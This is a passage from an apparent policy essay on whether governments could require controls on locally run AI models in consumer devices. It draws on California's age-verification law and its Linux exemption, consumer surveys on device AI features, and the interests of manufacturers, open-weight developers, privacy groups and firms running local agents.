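| Start of main requirement | About 2029, if feasible | No earlier than a year after official guidance | January 2027 |

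The printer laws would need new blocking technology, and many printers run software that hobbyists can replace. Operating-system companies already send updates to phones and PCs, so California can apply its age rule to existing devices through a few large firms. Owners lose very little, since the device accepts whatever age the account holder types in. A rule that removed the ability to run certain models would also be delivered through updates, but owners might miss that ability.

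The Act still met resistance from a small group. CyberInsider reports that Linux developers and the EFF objected that it could cover open-source operating systems, which volunteers often maintain. In August 2026 the legislature passed an amending bill, AB 1856, by 39–0 in the Senate and 69–0 in the Assembly. The bill would exempt anyone who distributes an operating system under terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Linuxiac's *California’s Age Verification Bill Passes with Linux Exemption Intact* concludes that this would leave most Linux systems outside the requirements.

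EFF attributes the exemption to public outrage. It still opposed the rest of the bill, which would also require browsers and websites to ask for users' ages. The campaign protected the open-source projects but did not stop the policy. Linux runs on only a small share of home computers, but its users succeeded because they had a specific complaint that lawmakers could satisfy without giving up anything they cared about.

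A similar exemption would do more damage in an AI law, because owners could escape controls in Windows by installing Linux. People who evade an age setting are often teenagers who want an app, while the worst threats from local AI involve determined adults. But removing the exemption would bring back objections from the programmers who maintain the software that much of local AI depends on.

### Who would defend local AI

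Most owners of AI-capable devices have shown little attachment to those features. In a CNET survey published in July 2025, 11% of American smartphone owners said AI features would lead them to upgrade, compared with 62% who named price. SellCell, a website that compares offers for used phones, reported in December 2024 that 73% of iPhone users who had tried Apple's AI features thought they added little or no value. The figure for Samsung's features was 87%.

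These surveys measure interest in tools such as photo editing and message summaries, some of which run in the cloud. They provide little evidence about people who choose and install their own models, and they predate the stronger small models of 2026. But their results are consistent with Microsoft's decision to drop the Copilot+ label. Most owners would probably not have noticed if a government had restricted local models in 2025.

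Manufacturers have more at stake, because AI helps them sell expensive machines. Their case appears in reports such as *AI beyond data centers* (2025) by Access Partnership, a consultancy that helps businesses and governments open new markets. The consultancy estimates that by 2030 the world will need 32.8 quettaFLOPs (32.8 × 10³⁰ operations) of computing capacity for running AI models, and that data centres will supply only 14.1. It proposes that phones, PCs and other devices fill much of the gap of 18.7.

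The report states that running AI on devices could cut power use by up to 90%, but its own totals work out to 85%. Devices would save 507 of the 596 terawatt-hours of electricity that data centres would need to fill the gap. A larger problem is that Saad-Falcon and colleagues traced most of the energy saving to smaller models, which data centres could also run.

Manufacturers want to sell devices, but they don't necessarily want owners to run any model they like. Nvidia has limited its gaming cards both to satisfy export rules and to discourage cryptocurrency miners. Manufacturers would fight a cap on memory because it would reduce their sales. A rule that made them block certain models might require only some engineering work, especially if their competitors faced the same rule.

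Developers of open-weight models and of the programs that run them would lose more from a requirement to block models, because their businesses and hobbies depend on people being able to install what they publish. The programmers among them could organise through their existing online communities. The Linux exemption suggests that lawmakers will listen when such a group can point to a rule that volunteers could not follow.

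Privacy is the defenders' most widely appealing argument. Access Partnership cites a survey in which more than half of smartphone users worried about AI having access to their data. This worry doesn't always change what people buy, and most people still use cloud chatbots. It may matter more when a government proposes to inspect people's devices, as Apple's critics showed, because even people who have never run a local model can object to software that searches their files.

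Companies with working local agents would be best placed to resist later restrictions. These agents are new in 2026, though IDC expects firms to adopt them. A company that spends $500,000 on workstations and then rebuilds its accounting around the agents would have the kind of commitment Pierson describes. It could accept a rule that blocked dangerous biology models, because its accounting agents don't need them. It would resist a rule that forced it to replace the machines or send its records to a cloud provider.

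The timing of a proposal could therefore matter more than total sales. In 2026 a legislature could probably require dormant controls in new devices without offending many people who rely on local AI, although privacy groups would object. If firms adopt agents as IDC expects, the same proposal made a few years later would also have to satisfy those firms' managers and software suppliers.
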